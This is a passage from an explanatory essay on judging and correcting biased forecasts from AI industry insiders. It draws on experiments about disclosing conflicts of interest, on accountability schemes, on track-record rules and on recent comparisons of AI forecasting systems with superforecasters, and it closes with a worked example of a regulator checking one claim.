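Biases also change over time. A company's leaders may make bolder forecasts before a share sale and more careful ones while legislators are drafting rules. Suppose the insider's bias varies around its two-year average with a variance of 3. Subtracting the average then leaves an expected squared error of 1 + 3 = 4, and the insider's best weight falls from 90% to 69%. The insider's corrected forecast becomes less accurate than the outsider's only if the variance of the bias exceeds 8, so an unstable bias is usually a reason to give a forecast less weight, not to ignore it.

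### Disclosing the stake

The most common remedy for conflicts of interest is to make advisers disclose them. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can make the advice worse.

Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in full. The researchers divided 147 students into advisers and estimators. Advisers examined a jar of coins closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed the value. Estimators and some advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, while other advisers earned more when it was high. In one version, a note under the suggestion told the estimator about this conflict of interest. The jars held $18.16 on average.

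| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosing the conflict of interest raised the advisers' suggestions by $4. Estimators who knew about the conflict moved further from the advice, but only by about $2.50 more. Their average guess was almost exactly right, because the inflated advice happened to offset people's tendency to underestimate the value of coins in a jar. Individual guesses were further off, however.

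Cain suggests two reasons for the extra inflation. Advisers may feel free to exaggerate because they think the listener has had fair warning. They may also exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect the listener to apply.

A second experiment, with 261 people, used the sale prices of four houses instead of coin jars, an unusual subject that the first estimators knew little about. Estimators had photographs and details of each house and kept the same adviser for all four rounds. The houses sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,500, those with an undisclosed conflict $236,137, and those with a disclosed conflict $255,394.

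Other experiments had different results. Ismayilov and Potters (2013), in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, found that deceptive advice was equally common with and without disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review studies in which disclosure improved advice and argue that those studies made lying unrealistically easy to detect. In one, advisers knew the true value within such a narrow range that an inflated suggestion was plainly a lie. In another, investors could request a punishment that was automatically applied if the advice was bad. Cain is defending his own results, but the argument fits technology forecasts well, because nobody can prove that a forecast for 2035 is a lie, and the forecaster may believe it.

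Disclosure works better when people can refuse the conflict of interest. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) had advisers tell other people how many dots in a grid were filled. Advisers who were stuck with a conflict overstated the number by 92 dots on average if they had to disclose it and by 29 if they did not. Other advisers could choose between a payment that rewarded high guesses and one that rewarded accurate ones. The share who chose the conflict fell from 63% when it was secret to 33% when they had to disclose it. With disclosure, the average overstatement also fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of listeners who got the answer right rose from 14% to 35%.

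A disclosure rule is more useful for outside evaluators and panel members, who can turn down a company's money, than for the company's founders, who can't easily give up their stakes. Everyone already knows that the head of an AI company gains from its success, but they can't tell from that how large the bias is.

Warnings may not help readers much either. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated figures such as the US population after seeing a suggested answer 50% too high or too low. Some also read that the suggestion came from someone trying to push them in that direction. The suggestions strongly influenced their answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. A reader who wants an independent estimate should write it down before seeing the insider's.

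### Judging forecasters by process or by results

Employers can change the incentives themselves by changing what they hold forecasters responsible for. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe "accountability ping-pong", a cycle in which critics blame the agencies for a missed threat, then for a false alarm.

An analyst who expects four times as much blame for a missed attack as for a false alarm minimizes expected blame by warning whenever the chance of an attack is above 20%, so a warning might mean 25% or 95%. After a scandal over a false alarm, the blame might reverse, and the same analyst would stay silent until the chance passed 80%. Tetlock and Mellers want rival political camps to agree in advance on measures of accuracy that keep the probability of an event separate from the consequences of getting it wrong. The analyst could then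 report 25%, and an official could decide whether that was enough to act on.

Employers can judge forecasters on process, meaning how they reached a forecast, or on outcome, meaning how accurate it was. Many psychologists have favoured judging process, because people who fear a bad outcome may become defensive. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) tested this over a longer period than usual, randomly assigning more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament. Forecasters judged on outcomes were more accurate than those judged on process. The result favours the scoring that two of the researchers, Tetlock and Mellers, have long recommended, but random assignment makes it fairly strong evidence.

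The best choice also depends on the task. De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that judging people on their process rather than their outcomes improved relatively simple judgments but not more complex ones, in which the meaning of one clue depends on the others. Forecasts of new technology are usually complex in this way. For example, cheaper computing power matters much more if developers know how to use it.

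Neither method works in every case. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally did not help on tasks that were politically charged or depended heavily on chance, and sometimes made performance worse. Long-range AI forecasts are often both. An employer can still ask someone making forecasts for 2035 to forecast next year's results too, and judge them on the short-range forecasts.

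### Asking for forecasts anonymously

The advisers in the coin experiment also gave a private estimate, with a bonus for accuracy. Advisers whose conflict was disclosed made suggestions $7.68 higher than those without a conflict, but their private estimates were only $1.33 higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking privately and paying for accuracy would therefore have removed more than 80% of the distortion.

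The remaining part may be larger outside the laboratory, where people have years rather than minutes to persuade themselves.

Anonymity alone did not stop the exaggeration. The estimators did not know the advisers' names, but the advisers still earned more when the estimators guessed high. Anonymity removes rewards and punishments tied to the forecaster's name, such as fame or a manager's anger, but not rewards tied to the number itself.

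Averaging many answers weakens that second reward. In the first section's formula, a reward of b per unit of stated probability leads a forecaster to overstate by b/2. If the reward depends on the average of n people's answers, each person can move the average by only 1/n of their own exaggeration, so the best overstatement falls to b/(2n). With b = 0.4, a lone forecaster overstates by 20 percentage points, while each of 50 respondents overstates by 0.4. This assumes that respondents care at least somewhat about accuracy. Otherwise, even a tiny reward would lead them to answer 100%.

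Neither anonymity nor averaging corrects motivated belief or selection, and anonymity can also make it impossible to check anyone's record. An outside organisation can keep records checkable by giving each respondent a permanent code and publishing each code's scores once the outcomes are known. In a small team, colleagues may still recognise one another's answers, so the organisation should publish only group results.

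### Which forecasts a track record must include

Some websites already score AI leaders' public forecasts, but a record made up of the most famous claims mostly measures how well bold claims do. Selective use of later evidence can also distort a record. In October 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's news feed, *The Wire* (2026), listed a report that OpenAI's revenue was running $20 billion below earlier projections, and presented it as a sign of the gap between hype and revenue. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic together had passed superforecasters' year-end revenue forecast by July. A record that includes only one of these facts makes either insiders look too optimistic or outsiders look too cautious.

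A fair track record needs a rule, set in advance, for which claims to include. The rule could cover every claim about capabilities, revenue or jobs that a company's leaders make in testimony, official filings and the company's own publications. The record keeper should save each claim's original wording and date, and should also count the claims that are too vague to score. Suppose a leader makes 50 claims, of which 20 have a date and a clear test, and 12 of those 20 come true. The record would show that 40% of the leader's claims were precise enough to score and that 60% of those were correct.

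Even when every forecast is recorded, a forecaster can improve their average score by adding easy questions. Twenty hard forecasts with an average Brier score of 0.30 look poor, but adding 80 near-certain ones that average 0.01 improves the overall score to 0.068. Comparing each forecast with those others made on the same question at the same time removes this advantage.

### AI systems as forecasters

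An AI system has no manager to please or career to protect, and it can answer the same question a thousand times without getting bored. These advantages matter because the best AI systems now rival the best human forecasters.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores AI systems on questions about published data, such as share prices, and on questions from prediction platforms. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026 the results of several systems were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. The best system, from the start-up Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the platform questions. Others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. The institute noted that the superforecasters had last answered in 2024, so the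 comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, replied within weeks in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their answers, although discussion and updating are part of their method. It adds that a database can settle many of the questions, and that AI systems may simply copy the market prices that the benchmark shows them. Forecasts from one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

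Good Judgment would lose business if customers believed that a cheap AI system was just as accurate. Its objections can still be checked, and some are stronger than others. The first is sound, and the institute partly concedes it. As evidence that superforecasters beat the market, Good Judgment cites the US Federal Reserve's September 2025 interest rate cut, which they gave a 100% chance while the market was in the low 90s. But a market at 92% has a Brier score of only 0.0064 on that question, so the superforecasters' score was barely better.

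*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored significantly worse than the market price, so most would have done better to copy it. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to showing that they could beat it. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% was "about right". On the 57 platform questions that had settled, they had a better Brier score than the market (0.083 against 0.100). Without the prices, the institute's own baseline models did little better than someone who always answers 50%. The best AI system and the superforecasters therefore both added a little to what traders already knew, and copying doesn't explain why the AI system kept up.

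Metaculus, the volunteer forecasting site, avoids relying on old human forecasts by running a new contest each season. Its professional forecasters and AI systems (bots) answer the same questions, and in the spring 2026 contest Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the ten best bots lost to ten professionals by about 20 points a question. Wilson (2026) reported in December, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, that the margin was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 93% of the time. Good Judgment's remark that the professionals had led every contest "by a large margin" no longer holds.

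The professionals still have a slight lead as individuals, since four of the ten beat every bot. The bots' strength also depends on choosing good ones. When Wilson pooled all 274, the combined forecast lost by 12 points a question.

These contests use questions that settle within months. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, argued that even excellent forecasters are not ideally suited to long-term questions, and the same doubt applies to machines whose accuracy has been shown only on short-term ones.

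### What the makers of AI forecasters pass on

The people who build AI forecasters have career incentives, even though the systems themselves don't. A start-up that sells forecasts has reason to make its system accurate, but it also chooses which results to advertise. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported in August that AI systems held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament. De Neufville works with one of the competing start-ups, but anyone can check the leaderboard.

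Prizes can also distort what builders do. In spring 2026, builders competed for $50,000 and were ranked by total score, so a builder might gain from a system that takes more risks than accuracy justifies, as human contestants do. The lottery described in the section on reputation would reduce this incentive.

AI models face a sharper conflict of interest when they forecast questions about their own developers. One of Metaculus's spring questions asked whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public by mid-March, and some of the bots that answered ran on OpenAI's models. A developer that trains its models to speak well of the company could unintentionally make them forecast better prospects or lower risks for it. Researchers could test for this by asking models from several developers the same questions about every developer. If each model rated its own developer's prospects higher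 than the other models did, researchers could use the difference to estimate how much to subtract from its forecasts.

People who build forecasting bots also pass their assumptions on to the bots. Metaculus tells its own bots that they are professional forecasters "interviewing for a job", and that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is sound advice on most subjects, but on AI it may lead bots to repeat the superforecasters' mistake. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that last summer top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in 2026. AI solved one within months, so the forecast has a Brier score of 0.90. Nobody has shown that such instructions caused the error, and some experts Alexander consulted doubt that forecasting AI is a special problem.

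Averaging human and AI forecasts does not remove errors they share. Ten systems built on the same few language models also provide much less independent evidence than ten people with different backgrounds.

Policymakers often need conditional forecasts, such as how a law would change the risk of an accident. Alexander writes that about a year ago AI systems were significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions, and that experts think they are still worse than superforecasters. So an AI system's good record on ordinary questions is not yet a reason to trust its estimate of what a law would do.

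### Checking one insider's forecast

Suppose the head of an AI company tells an accounting regulator, "Within a year, our systems will prepare small companies' annual accounts without human help." The regulator must decide whether to start writing rules for such accounts, a job that would take 18 months. It could proceed as follows.

1. Get an independent estimate first. The regulator asks staff who haven't heard the claim when they expect such a system, and their median answer is four years.

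2. Turn the claim into a question that someone can settle. The regulator asks when an AI system will prepare accounts for 200 small companies, with no human edits, and have independent accountants approve at least 95% of them without knowing who prepared them. It leaves out the effect on accountants' jobs, because the company has no special knowledge of that.

3. Ask for more than one date. The regulator asks the company for its probabilities for one, two and three years. It also has an outside body survey the company's engineers anonymously, and their median is 22 months. The gap between this and the leader's 12 months may be shading, or the leader may simply be more optimistic.

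4. List what the speaker gains from each answer. An early date attracts customers, while a late one might delay the rules. The regulator uses the list to decide whom else to ask, not to guess the direction of the bias.

5. Correct the claim using the record. By Todd's rule of thumb, leaders' six-month forecasts took six to 18 months to come true. Stretched to a one-year forecast, this gives one to three years. The regulator takes the middle, 24 months, with a typical error of six months.

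6. Correct the outside estimate in the same way. The staff's earlier estimates about AI were a year too late on average, so the regulator cuts their four years to three, with a typical error of 18 months.

7. Weight the two. The variances are 36 and 324, a ratio of one to nine as in the battery example, so the combined estimate is 0.9 × 24 + 0.1 × 36, or about 25 months.

8. Check whether doubt about the correction changes the decision. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the combined estimate has a typical error of about six months, and there is a 10% chance that the system will arrive before the rules could be ready. But Todd's rule is untested on one-year forecasts. If the typical error is really 12 months, the chance is 27%. Suppose that having no rules in time would cost five times as much as writing them too early. The regulator should then start if the chance is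 above one in six, so the narrower estimate favours waiting and the wider one favours starting. Because the correction is rough, the wider estimate is the more reasonable one, and the regulator should start.

9. Record the claim, every estimate and the test, and run the test each year. If the company's system passes after 12 months, the regulator should adjust that leader's next forecast by less. If it takes three years, the regulator should adjust it by more.
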